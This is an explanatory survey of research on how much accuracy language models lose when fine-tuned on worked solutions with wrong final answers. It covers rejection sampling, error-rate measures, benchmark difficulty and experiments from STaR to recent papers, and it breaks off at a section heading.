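# Training language models on incorrect reasoning: how much accuracy is lost, and how the loss depends on task difficulty

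## How models are trained on worked solutions, and what counts as an incorrect one

To make a language model better at mathematics, programming and other problems that take several steps, developers commonly train it on worked solutions written by another model. Each solution consists of a reasoning trace (the written steps) followed by a final answer. Developers usually discard solutions with a wrong final answer before training. This filter requires a reference answer for every problem and shrinks the training set, so its practical value depends on how much accuracy it saves. In some experiments, models trained on wrong-answer solutions improved almost as much as models trained on correct ones, though the loss in accuracy looks much larger on some harder tasks.

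A teacher model writes the solutions, and a student model trains on them. The teacher is often larger than the student, but it need not be. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) used the same training step for a student learning from a stronger teacher (knowledge distillation), a model learning from its own solutions (self-improvement), and a strong student learning from a weaker teacher.

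### The training loss

The method is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the student's parameters so that the teacher's text becomes more probable. For a problem $x$ and a solution with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, training minimizes the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote at position $t$, given the problem and the tokens before it. The sum usually covers only the solution. *Aegis* (2025), for example, masks the input tokens so that the student learns to write responses rather than prompts.

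This formula does not depend on whether a token is correct. Suppose a problem asks how many eggs Ana uses if she bakes 2 cakes with 2 eggs each and then uses 3 more eggs. The teacher writes "2 × 2 + 3 = 8", but after the equals sign the student assigns a probability of 0.90 to "7" and 0.02 to "8". The loss on the last token is then −log 0.02, or about 3.9. If the teacher had written "7", the loss would have been about 0.1.

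*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the derivative of the loss, which determines the size of the correction. The derivative with respect to the student's raw score for a token is $p - 1$ if the teacher wrote that token and $p$ otherwise. In the egg problem, this is −0.98 for "8" and +0.90 for "7". Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its derivative, so it strongly raises the false digit's score and strongly lowers the true digit's. On every earlier token, however, the student gets the same training as it would from a correct solution, because "2 × 2 + 3 =" is the right setup.

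Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VCORE*, describe the standard loss as treating each token as equally informative and reliable. They call equal weighting a natural default because it gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the data distribution. But if the teacher makes mistakes, that distribution includes them. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, note that the loss also assumes the written token is the only right one. This is rarely true even in a flawless solution, since another phrasing or order of steps would usually work as well.

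Some researchers therefore replace $-\log p$ with $-p$. The derivative becomes $-p(1-p)$, or about −0.02 for "8" in the egg problem, so the push towards that token is fifty times smaller. Tokens to which the student assigns a very low probability have little effect on training. Xie and colleagues note that this can be a drawback, because a low probability may mean either that the token is wrong or that the student lacks the knowledge that training should supply. The loss is the same in both cases, which is one reason developers prefer to remove errors from the data before training.

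### Rejection sampling and what it keeps

Developers usually remove incorrect solutions by rejection sampling. The teacher model writes several solutions to each problem, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the solutions differ. A program extracts the final answer from each solution, keeps the solutions whose answer matches the problem's reference answer, and deletes the rest. The student model then trains on the solutions that remain. Bansal and colleagues trace the approach to a 2022 paper by Zelikman and colleagues. One problem can yield several usable solutions. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which the sampled solutions all reach the answer 10, some in two calculations and some in one.

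Developers now routinely sample several responses per prompt and keep only the correct ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collected about 600,000 reasoning samples this way. *SimCT* (2026) draws eight candidates per prompt from each of two teacher models and, if several pass the check, keeps the shortest. When a program can't check the answer to a problem, *SimCT* checks only form, using rules such as a non-empty final answer in the expected format and a limit of 4,096 tokens, so incorrect solutions that meet these rules are kept.

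Comparing answers takes care because the same number can be written in several ways. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MATH benchmark, which requires the final answer in a marked box. Its checker accepts 0.5 for 1/2 and ignores differences in spacing. For programming problems, unit tests replace the reference answer, and a program passes if it gives the expected output on each test.

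Suppose now that the teacher writes four solutions to the egg problem, whose reference answer is 7.

| Kind of solution | What the teacher writes | Result of the answer check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 | Kept |
| Near-miss: sound plan, small slip | 2 × 2 + 3 = 8 | Discarded |
| Wrong plan | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 | Discarded |
| Right answer by wrong steps | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | Kept |

The last solution adds the number of eggs per cake to the number of cakes, which makes no sense. It reaches the right answer only because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. If Ana had baked three cakes, the same method would have given 8 instead of 9. The check keeps this solution but discards the near-miss, which uses the right method and makes one arithmetic error.

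Matching the final answer does not ensure that the reasoning is correct, as the egg problem shows. *Aryabhata* (2025), a report on a model for a mathematics entrance exam, describes it as a way to ensure logical correctness, but Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had already acknowledged in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Some developers therefore add a second check. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), another model scores each trace for coherence, and the developers favor problems on which the sampled solutions agree, to screen out lucky guesses.

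A "correct-answer solution" here is one whose final answer matches the reference, regardless of its steps, and a "wrong-answer solution" is one whose final answer does not.

### Measuring how wrong a training set is

The simplest measure is the outcome error rate, the share of solutions in a training set that have a wrong final answer. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) raised this rate from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten points by replacing reference solutions with ones that had wrong final answers.

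The same researchers argued that this measure does not capture how severe the errors are, and proposed a step error rate. A step counts as an error if it is logically incorrect or irrelevant to the steps before it. A step that reasons correctly from an earlier wrong value does not count. If the teacher writes the near-miss in two lines, "2 × 2 = 5" and "5 + 3 = 8", only the first line is an error, since 5 + 3 equals 8.

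Each of the four egg solutions has two steps. Two of the four answers are wrong, so the outcome error rate is 50 percent, and three of the eight steps are bad, so the step error rate is 37.5 percent. The answer check removes the two solutions with wrong answers, which lowers the outcome error rate to zero. The step error rate falls only to 25 percent, because one of the four remaining steps is the meaningless addition.

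The near-miss and the wrong plan each have one bad step out of two in this short problem, so the step error rate does not distinguish them. It works better on long solutions. Solutions averaged 13 steps in a small sample of the hard problems that He and colleagues used. One slip in a solution of that length is about 8 percent of the steps, whereas a solution built on faulty logic can be wrong in most of them. A program can compute the outcome error rate in seconds, but to measure the step error rate, He and colleagues had to read solutions and count bad steps by hand, which they did for 60 wrong-answer solutions per teacher.

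Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, express a similar idea as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{mix}} = \lambda P_c + (1-\lambda) P_e$$

In this formula, $P_c$ is the distribution of correct steps, $P_e$ is the distribution of incorrect steps, and $\lambda$ is the proportion of steps that are correct, so $1-\lambda$ is the step error rate. The formula applies to both correct-answer and wrong-answer sets, and $\lambda$ may differ less between them than you would expect from their names.

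Wrong-answer solutions also differ in where they go wrong. For *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), two of the researchers sorted 601 wrong-answer traces into six error types, and about 94 percent fitted at least one. Errors early in a trace typically carried through to the end. Under He and colleagues' rule, such an error can make every later number wrong and still count as a single bad step.

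How wrong-answer solutions are selected also matters. For Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, Chandra and colleagues kept only solutions whose final answers obeyed the puzzle's rules. For programming, they kept programs that compiled but failed at least one test. Both choices exclude the crudest failures, so the results may not apply to everything a filter would normally remove.

### Which training sets researchers compare

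Researchers typically sort one pool of solutions into several training sets and train a separate copy of the student model on each. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 solutions for each of 3,000 problems. They trained separately on the 22,222 solutions with the correct answer and the 25,778 without it. Other experiments include an unfiltered set of all the sampled solutions.

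Comparing a student trained on wrong-answer solutions with the untrained student shows whether such solutions teach the student anything useful. Comparing it with a student trained on correct-answer solutions shows how much accuracy is lost by training on the wrong-answer ones. A developer deciding whether to filter needs to compare training on the unfiltered set with training on correct-answer solutions only. The penalty is the accuracy after training on correct-answer solutions minus the accuracy after training on wrong-answer or unfiltered ones, in percentage points.

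Training on wrong-answer solutions can improve a student model and still leave it less accurate than one trained on correct-answer solutions. Suppose a student scores 50 percent before training, 60 percent after training on correct-answer solutions, and 52 percent after training on wrong-answer ones. The wrong-answer solutions add 2 points, a fifth of the available gain, which leaves a penalty of 8 points. The result looks much better as a ratio of final scores, since 52 is 87 percent of 60. Yu and colleagues report that, on their mathematics benchmarks, students trained on wrong-answer solutions reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and 94.7 percent of the gain. The second figure is more informative because the first includes accuracy the student already had before training.

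Unequal set sizes can also distort a comparison. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares an unfiltered set of 1,000 solutions with the 421 of them that have correct answers. This is a realistic choice for a developer, because filtering leaves less data. But it is a poor test of whether errors do harm, since the benefit of more than twice as many examples could hide any harm. Chandra and colleagues faced the opposite imbalance on school-level word problems, with 6,913 correct-answer solutions and only 594 wrong-answer ones, so they cut the correct-answer set to 594.

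Correct-only and wrong-only sets of the same size can still contain different mixes of problems. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) notes that simpler problems tend to yield more correct responses. If a teacher solves a problem in 15 of 16 attempts, that problem supplies 15 solutions to the correct-only set and one to the wrong-only set. Unless researchers match the problems, the two sets differ in their problems as well as in the correctness of their solutions. Chandra and colleagues tried to limit this by drawing one correct and one wrong solution per problem where both existed.

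Some experiments also include human-written solutions. A student model may learn less from these than from model-written solutions with wrong answers because the style differs. Comparing the two therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by training on incorrect reasoning.

### Benchmarks and the meanings of difficulty

Five benchmarks recur in this research, where their scores serve to compare one training set with another.

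- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH contains 12,500 problems from high school competitions, which Hendrycks and colleagues graded from level 1 to level 5 by their difficulty for humans.
- AIME is an American competition whose problems sit at level 5 on that scale; the 2024 set, as *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025) lists it, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.
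- Countdown asks for a target number, using three or four given numbers exactly once each and the basic operations of arithmetic.
- LiveCodeBench tests programming and, according to *LiveCodeBench* (2024), keeps adding new problems so that models cannot have met them in training.

Whether the penalty rises from the easier to the harder items in this list is a question about benchmark difficulty, meaning how hard the test problems are. The difficulty of the training problems can be quite different. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, separated the two by dividing each dataset into ten groups of increasing difficulty, training on one group and testing on the others.

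They ranked the problems by fitting a model from educational testing to the results of thousands of language models. In this model, a solver with ability $\theta$ answers a problem of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)})$. The ranking agreed poorly with human measures. For example, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with the fitted difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler measure, the share of eight language models that fail a problem. Its correlation with human difficulty ratings was 0.35 on one set of competition problems and 0.54 on another. A level 5 label is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a problem is for a language model.

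Difficulty also depends on the student. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) defines it as one minus the student's accuracy, so the difficulty of MATH varies from student to student. When Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH in 2021, the models they tested scored between 3.0 and 6.9 percent. Chandra and colleagues used two small students, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which solved 12 and 53 percent of a 500-problem MATH test, respectively, before any fine-tuning and without examples in the prompt. The same Qwen model solved none of the Countdown puzzles, although they require only elementary arithmetic.

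The difficulty of the test, the difficulty of the training problems and the difficulty for the student can differ within one experiment. Yu and colleagues filtered a large collection of mathematics problems, keeping only those that a student had answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts. This left 444 problems for one student and 643 for a larger one. The training problems were therefore easy for these students, but the test benchmarks included AIME.

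## The case for keeping only solutions with correct answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a student to copy the mistakes in its data, so a student that perfectly imitated an unfiltered set would make errors as often as its teacher. If the set were filtered to keep only solutions with correct answers, a perfect imitator would write only solutions that reach the right answer, and could become more accurate than its teacher on those problems.

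The final answer also gives evidence about the steps before it. A wrong answer means that at least one step went wrong, unless the reference answer is mistaken or the program misreads the solution. A right answer is weaker evidence that every step is sound, but selecting for it can still remove most flawed solutions. Suppose each solution has ten steps and each step has a 95 percent chance of being sound. About 60 of every 100 solutions then contain no error. If one in ten of the 40 flawed solutions still reaches the right answer, keeping only solutions with right answers leaves 64, of which 60, or 94 percent, are sound throughout.

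Checking a solution's final answer is easy when developers already have the reference answers, whereas finding the bad steps directly would take a careful reader or another model. Developers can also replace discarded solutions by sampling more from the teacher, at least for problems it sometimes solves. Because filtering is this easy, even slight harm from solutions with wrong answers would justify removing them.

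### From STaR to current datasets

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write solutions to a large set of problems. They kept the solutions with correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the fine-tuned model to write the next round of solutions. The paper states as an assumption that reasoning is better when it leads to a correct answer than when it does not.

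They also gave a mathematical justification. If $J$ is the expected number of problems that the model answers correctly, its gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a problem, $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the reasoning trace and answer that the model samples, and $y_i$ is the reference answer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so solutions with wrong answers contribute nothing to the gradient. Fine-tuning on the filtered solutions approximates a step along this gradient.

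When a model trains on its own samples without a filter for correct answers, the expected gradient is zero, because raising the probability of every solution in proportion to how often the model already writes it changes nothing on average. The filter therefore determines the direction of the expected update. This argument is weaker when the teacher is a different model, because the teacher's text differs from the student's, and the student can learn from it even without a filter.

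On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6 percent with worked examples in its prompt, 60.0 percent after fine-tuning on answers alone, and 68.8 percent after STaR. On GSM8K, it scored 3.1, 5.8 and 10.1 percent, respectively. The filter kept only a quarter of the GSM8K training problems, because the model never answered the rest correctly. To recover some of the failed problems, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked it for reasoning that led there, and removed the hint before training. This raised the scores to 72.5 percent on CommonsenseQA and 10.7 percent on GSM8K. Filtered training improved accuracy, but the filter's contribution can't be measured from these scores because none of the baselines trained on unfiltered solutions.

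A side experiment by Zelikman and colleagues gives more direct evidence that bad reasoning does harm. When they sampled with more randomness to collect extra solutions, more of the correct answers came from incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. In multi-digit addition, the written working gradually became meaningless. They also warned that the filter works poorly when guessing often succeeds, as on yes-or-no questions. In the ten-step example above, a flawed solution to a yes-or-no question would pass about half the time, and only 75 percent of the solutions that passed would be sound.

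*STaR* left open how to filter bad reasoning in such cases. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) describes one stricter check, a tool that guides a model through logic problems and certifies its deductions. Training on all guided solutions with correct answers raised the accuracy of LLaMA 13B from 72 to 80 percent after one round. Training only on solutions with certified reasoning raised it to as much as 86 percent.

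STaR is still a standard baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as the main iterative baseline, though it reports that STaR greatly worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Recent datasets also filter solutions by their answers, often less strictly. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) describe OpenMathReasoning, a dataset of 540,000 mathematics problems from online forums. They collected 5.2 million solutions from two teacher models and discarded 2 million that did not reach the expected answer.

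Moshkov and colleagues had extracted an expected answer from the forums for only 190,000 of the problems. For the other 350,000, most of them proofs rewritten as questions with a definite answer, they treated the most common answer among the sampled solutions as correct. The filter therefore tests whether solutions agree for almost two thirds of the problems, so it will keep errors that the teachers make consistently and discard correct solutions that are in the minority.

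In *MINDLOOM*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) generated the problems as well as the solutions. They used a language model to make simple questions harder by adding reasoning requirements one at a time. For each new question, they sampled three solutions, had a judging model grade them, and kept the question only if at least one passed. They also tested the method without this filter.

### Training without the filter

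Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar in 2024, in a study of how to use a fixed amount of sampling compute. The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the model's size, so Gemma2-9B can produce three solutions with the compute Gemma2-27B needs for one. After solutions with wrong answers were filtered out, a Gemma-7B student trained on the smaller model's solutions scored about 6 percent higher on MATH, in relative terms, than one trained on the larger model's. With more attempts, the smaller model solved more of the problems at least once, and filtering removed its wrong answers.

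Bansal and colleagues then kept all the solutions, to imitate a setting without reference answers. More than 65 percent of the Gemma solutions to MATH had wrong final answers. The smaller teacher lost its advantage, and students of the larger one did slightly better. Filtering with a judging model cut the share of wrong answers to about 25 percent, but the larger teacher's students still did slightly better.

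Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment with two stronger teachers, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose unfiltered solutions were wrong 40 to 48 percent of the time. One Pro solution per problem cost as much as 35 from Flash. When only solutions with correct answers were kept, 35 Flash solutions per problem trained all three students better than 5 did. For Gemma-7B, the relative gain over training on Pro data was 31.6 percent with 35 solutions and 19.1 percent with 5. Without the filter, 5 solutions trained Gemma-7B and Gemma2-9B better than 35 did. Bansal and colleagues attributed this reversal to the larger number of bad solutions among the 35.

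They also graded 50 solutions from each Gemma teacher by hand to estimate the false positive rate, which is how often a solution with a correct answer contained incorrect reasoning. The smaller teacher's rate was 7 points higher than the larger teacher's on MATH and 2 points higher on GSM8K, and both teachers had much lower rates on GSM8K than on MATH. In a sample of 50, a gap of 7 points is only three or four solutions, but an automatic check of 500 solutions showed a similar pattern.

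When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students' solutions, students trained on the smaller teacher's data had false positive rates as low as those trained on the larger teacher's, so the gap in the training data did not carry over. This counts against a simple version of the imitation argument, in which students reproduce errors at the rate they see them. However, the two training sets differed only slightly, and all the solutions in them had correct answers.

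The starkest results for wrong-answer solutions come from reading comprehension. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter teacher model to write reasoning traces for SQuAD-v2, a collection of questions about short passages. They trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the traces with correct answers, the traces with incorrect answers, and the full set. They then tested each copy on BBQ, which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes. In BBQ's ambiguous items, the passage doesn't give enough information to answer the question, and the correct response is to say so. In the clear items, the passage contains the answer.

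| Training data | Age: ambiguous / clear | Religion: ambiguous / clear | Nationality: ambiguous / clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 15.8 / 77.8 | 12.5 / 66.5 | 15.3 / 68.8 |
| Incorrect answers only | 15.5 / 16.3 | 11.2 / 15.7 | 13.7 / 15.0 |
| Full set | 54.4 / 72.9 | 65.3 / 79.5 | 57.3 / 82.3 |
| Correct answers only | 70.0 / 89.1 | 86.5 / 88.2 | 80.4 / 94.5 |

Averaged over all six columns, the student answered 84.8 percent of questions correctly when trained only on solutions with correct answers, 68.6 percent when trained on the full set, and 14.6 percent when trained only on solutions with incorrect answers. Accuracy was thus about 16 points lower with unfiltered data and 70 points lower with wrong-answer solutions alone. Training on the full set still improved on the untrained student's average of 42.8 percent, despite the many errors in the data.

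Training on incorrect answers alone hurt the student most on the clear items, where the average fell from 71 to 16 percent, so the student lost an ability it had before training. Part of this drop may come from wording. Kabra and colleagues sorted the training answers by exact match, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, and they scored the test in a similar way. A student that learned to word its answers badly would lose points even if its reasoning were sound.

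Shen and colleagues also found that training on unfiltered data was worse than not training at all. Their largest student, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 89.2 percent on a 500-problem MATH test before any fine-tuning, 91.8 percent after training on filtered data, and 58.8 percent after training on unfiltered data. On AIME 2025, the corresponding scores were 40.0, 66.7 and 26.7 percent. Omitting the filter thus lowered the score by 33 points on MATH and by 40 points, or 12 of 30 problems, on AIME. No other component they removed from their method made as large a difference.

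### Wrong solutions as examples to avoid

These experiments train the student to imitate wrong-answer solutions. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, rejected that approach because they assumed, rather than found, that it would encourage more errors. They showed that wrong solutions are valuable when training makes the student less likely to produce them.

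Adding more correct solutions to the training data reduced errors slowly, especially on MATH. Two strong models wrote new problems with solutions, and smaller student models trained on increasing amounts of this data. Test error fell in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of examples. Doubling the data removed about 10 percent of the remaining errors on GSM8K but only 3 percent on MATH. When the data instead came from a fine-tuned student's own solutions, keeping only those with correct final answers, about half as many examples were needed to reach the same error.

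Setlur and colleagues then kept the set of problems fixed and added more of the student's solutions that had correct answers. The benefit leveled off, and on GSM8K the test error eventually rose. They blamed spurious steps, which are incorrect or irrelevant steps in solutions that still reach the correct answer.

One of their examples shows the difficulty. Four apples and three pears cost \$25, seven apples and six pears cost \$49, and the problem asks for the price of an apple. If $x$ is the price of an apple and $y$ the price of a pear, the efficient method is to double the first equation and subtract the second, which gives $x = 1$. Adding the two equations gives $11x + 9y = 74$, which is true but doesn't help find $x$.

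A solution can pass the answer check even if it adds the equations first, ignores the result, and then uses the efficient method. Training on it teaches the student model to associate the useless addition with the correct method that follows, an error that researchers call causal confusion. On a new problem, the student may write the addition and then continue from its result, which doesn't lead to the answer. More solutions of this kind strengthen the false association, so additional data can make the student worse.

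To test this account, Setlur and colleagues took solutions with correct answers and inserted steps that usually led the student model to a wrong answer. Every altered solution still ended with the correct answer. A model trained on them did worse than the model that had supplied the solutions.

Their remedy uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of solutions. For a problem $x$ with a preferred solution $y^+$ and a rejected solution $y^-$, the loss is

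$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model at the start, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the comparison. The loss falls as the preferred solution becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

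Pairing correct and wrong solutions at random did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning. It lowers the probability of everything in the wrong solution, including the good steps, and raises the probability of everything in the correct one, including the spurious steps. Setlur and colleagues therefore estimated the contribution of each step. If $Q_i$ is the chance of reaching the right answer after the first $i$ steps, the credit for step $i$ is

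$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

Setlur and colleagues estimated $Q_i$ by stopping a solution after step $i$, sampling several continuations, and checking their final answers. In the egg problem, suppose the student reaches the right answer 90 percent of the time after writing "2 × 2 = 4", but never after adding "4 × 3 = 12". The second step then has a credit of −0.9, which shows that the solution failed there. For each problem, they sampled eight wrong solutions, cut each one at the first step with the lowest chance of success, and used the shortened solution as the rejected member of a pair.

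Student models trained with this per-step method did as well as they would have after ordinary fine-tuning on eight times as many synthetic problems. The method also recovered more than 6 points for the model trained on inserted spurious steps. But it needs a reasonable starting model. In a path-finding exercise, a model that had already memorized its training data gained nothing, because the credit estimates relied on the same memorized patterns.

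The eightfold result supports keeping wrong solutions in a separate, labeled set rather than mixing them with correct ones. The method still needs the answer check to tell the two apart, and its gain comes from lowering the probability of bad steps, whereas supervised fine-tuning on an unfiltered set raises that probability.

### What else changes when the filter comes off

The main objection to this case is that several of the comparisons change more than the correctness of the solutions. In the Gemini experiment, one set had seven times as many solutions per problem as the other, but the share of wrong answers should have been about equal because the same teacher wrote both. The result suggests that adding more unfiltered data can hurt, but it cannot show how much accuracy the students would have lost if the amount of data had stayed the same and the share of wrong answers had risen.

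The teacher model in Kabra and colleagues' study answered each question once, so the correct-only and incorrect-only sets have no questions in common. The questions it got wrong may be harder, more ambiguous or badly labeled. The full set is also larger than the correct-only set, but size probably matters little, because when Kabra and colleagues cut the correct-answer data to a fifth in a separate test, the score on the age items fell only from 84.5 to 83.0 percent.

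The problem is more serious in *MINDLOOM*, because a language model wrote both the questions and their reference answers. Some questions may have no good answer, and others may have a wrong reference answer. The filter excludes any question without an accepted solution, so removing the filter brings back faulty questions as well as difficult ones. About 15 percent of the generated records had no accepted solution. The experiment does not show how much of the 33-point drop on the MATH test comes from faulty questions and how much comes from wrong steps in solutions to sound ones.

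This distinction may not matter much to a developer with machine-written questions, since the filter removes both flawed questions and wrong solutions. It matters a lot when the questions are sound and only some solutions are wrong. Chandra and colleagues come closest to a fair test of that case by pairing correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, but this isn't possible for problems the teacher model never solves.

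## The case that wrong-answer solutions teach almost as much

A solution with a wrong answer can still show a student how to work on a problem. It may split the problem into parts, check intermediate results and abandon an approach that fails, even if a slip in arithmetic makes the final answer wrong. If fine-tuning mainly teaches a way of working rather than new facts, discarding solutions with wrong answers removes many useful examples. Yu and colleagues call this view the Behavioral Hypothesis. It predicts that training on wrong solutions lowers accuracy only slightly, as long as the problems are sound and the solutions contain only isolated errors.

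One of their examples asks for the value of this product:

$$\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}$$

Each factor equals $(n+1)/n$ for $n$ from 1 to 501, and each numerator cancels the next factor's denominator, which leaves 502. In a wrong-answer solution, the teacher starts from $n = 2$ instead of $n = 1$ and gets 503/2. Otherwise, it uses the same pattern, writing out the factors and cancelling them as in the correct solution.

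### Ways of working that carry over

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four behaviors of this kind: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that fails), subgoal setting (dividing a problem into smaller ones) and backward chaining (starting from the desired result). As an example of backward chaining, a Countdown solver who needs to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 might notice that 32 is 8 × 4, and then look for a way to make 8 from the other three numbers, which gives (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

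The researchers trained two models on Countdown with reinforcement learning, which makes attempts that earn a reward more probable. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 percent accuracy, but Llama-3.2-3B reached only about 30 percent. The Qwen model already showed the four behaviors before training, and the Llama model mostly did not. When the researchers first fine-tuned the Llama model on solutions showing the behaviors, it caught up with the Qwen model during reinforcement learning. It did just as well when all of those solutions had wrong answers. Fine-tuning on meaningless filler of the same length left it at 30 to 35 percent, so longer output alone does not explain the improvement.

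However, the reinforcement learning stage rewarded correct answers, so it provided the correctness signal that the fine-tuning data lacked. The experiment shows that wrong-answer solutions can prepare a model for further training, but not how accurate the model would be after fine-tuning on them alone.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that ways of working also carry over with fine-tuning alone. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on sets of about 20,000 examples and tested the models on 500 MATH problems and on AIME 2024.

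| Training data | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 |
| Countdown puzzles, long traces | 91.5 | 41.7 |
| Mathematics problems, final write-ups only | 82.4 | 17.0 |
| Mathematics problems, long traces | 95.1 | 66.0 |
| Mathematics problems, human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 14.0 |

Countdown requires only elementary arithmetic, so the student could not have learned algebra or geometry from it. Even so, long Countdown traces helped more than correct write-ups of real mathematics problems. Long traces on mathematics problems helped most, which suggests that the subject also matters.

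The benefit depends on the student model. Training on Countdown traces raised the scores of InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model despite its size, by less than a point on both tests. The smallest student, Qwen3-1.7B, gained little or got worse even when trained on mathematics traces with verified answers. Ren and colleagues suggest that weak models copy the length of the traces without learning the procedure. They did not compare correct-answer with wrong-answer solutions, so their results support the idea behind the hypothesis but do not show how large the penalty is.

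### Wrong answers, random digits and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much accuracy is lost by training on wrong-answer solutions. Their teacher model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote long traces for difficult mathematics problems. They trained one copy of the student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 4,618 correct-answer solutions and another on the same number of wrong-answer solutions. They also damaged the correct-answer solutions in various ways and trained a fresh copy of the student on each version.

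| Training data | Average over four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct-answer solutions | 66.3 |
| Wrong-answer solutions | 63.1 |
| 50 percent of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70 percent of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 67 percent of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
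| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

Wrong answers lowered the student's score by 3.2 points, leaving it with two thirds of the gain. That fraction assumes the untrained student averaged 56.7, but the four scores Li and colleagues report for it average 54.2. From that starting point, wrong-answer solutions provided 73 percent of the gain, and training on shuffled steps still left the student slightly better than before.

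These averages are not very precise because two of the four benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems. A single AIME problem changes the average by 0.8 points.

Li and colleagues had another model split each trace into steps wherever the teacher checked its work or changed direction. They then shuffled or deleted steps only in this exploratory part and kept the final write-up, so each damaged example still ended with a correct, explained solution. The student trained on shuffled steps picked up the style of the traces but not their logic. More than 92 percent of its responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

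They concluded that students learn mainly from the structure of a trace, the way its steps follow from one another, and much less from the content of individual steps. Two other experiments fit this view. Training on short solutions from a public mathematics dataset lowered the student's average to 43.8, well below its starting point. A method that updates less than 5 percent of the parameters worked about as well as full fine-tuning. Earlier research had found that this method is poor at teaching new knowledge, so its success here suggests that the students needed little new knowledge.

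The tolerance for random digits is weaker evidence than it appears. If 70 percent of digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, the original digit still appears in about 37 percent of positions, because one replacement in ten matches it by chance. Each wrong digit appears in only about 7 percent, so the right digit remains the most common and the errors largely cancel out. When every digit is random, the right digit is no more common than any other, and accuracy falls to 2.7 percent. A teacher model's own mistakes may not cancel out, because if it misapplies the same formula on many problems, the student sees the same error repeatedly.

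The shuffling result can also be read to mean that correctness still matters, but the final answer is a poor measure of it. He and colleagues count a step as an error if it is irrelevant to the steps before it, so shuffled solutions have a high step error rate even though their outcome error rate is zero. The student did 7 points better when trained on the wrong-answer solutions, which have an outcome error rate of 100 percent but may contain many sound steps.

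### Wrong-only training with other students and subjects

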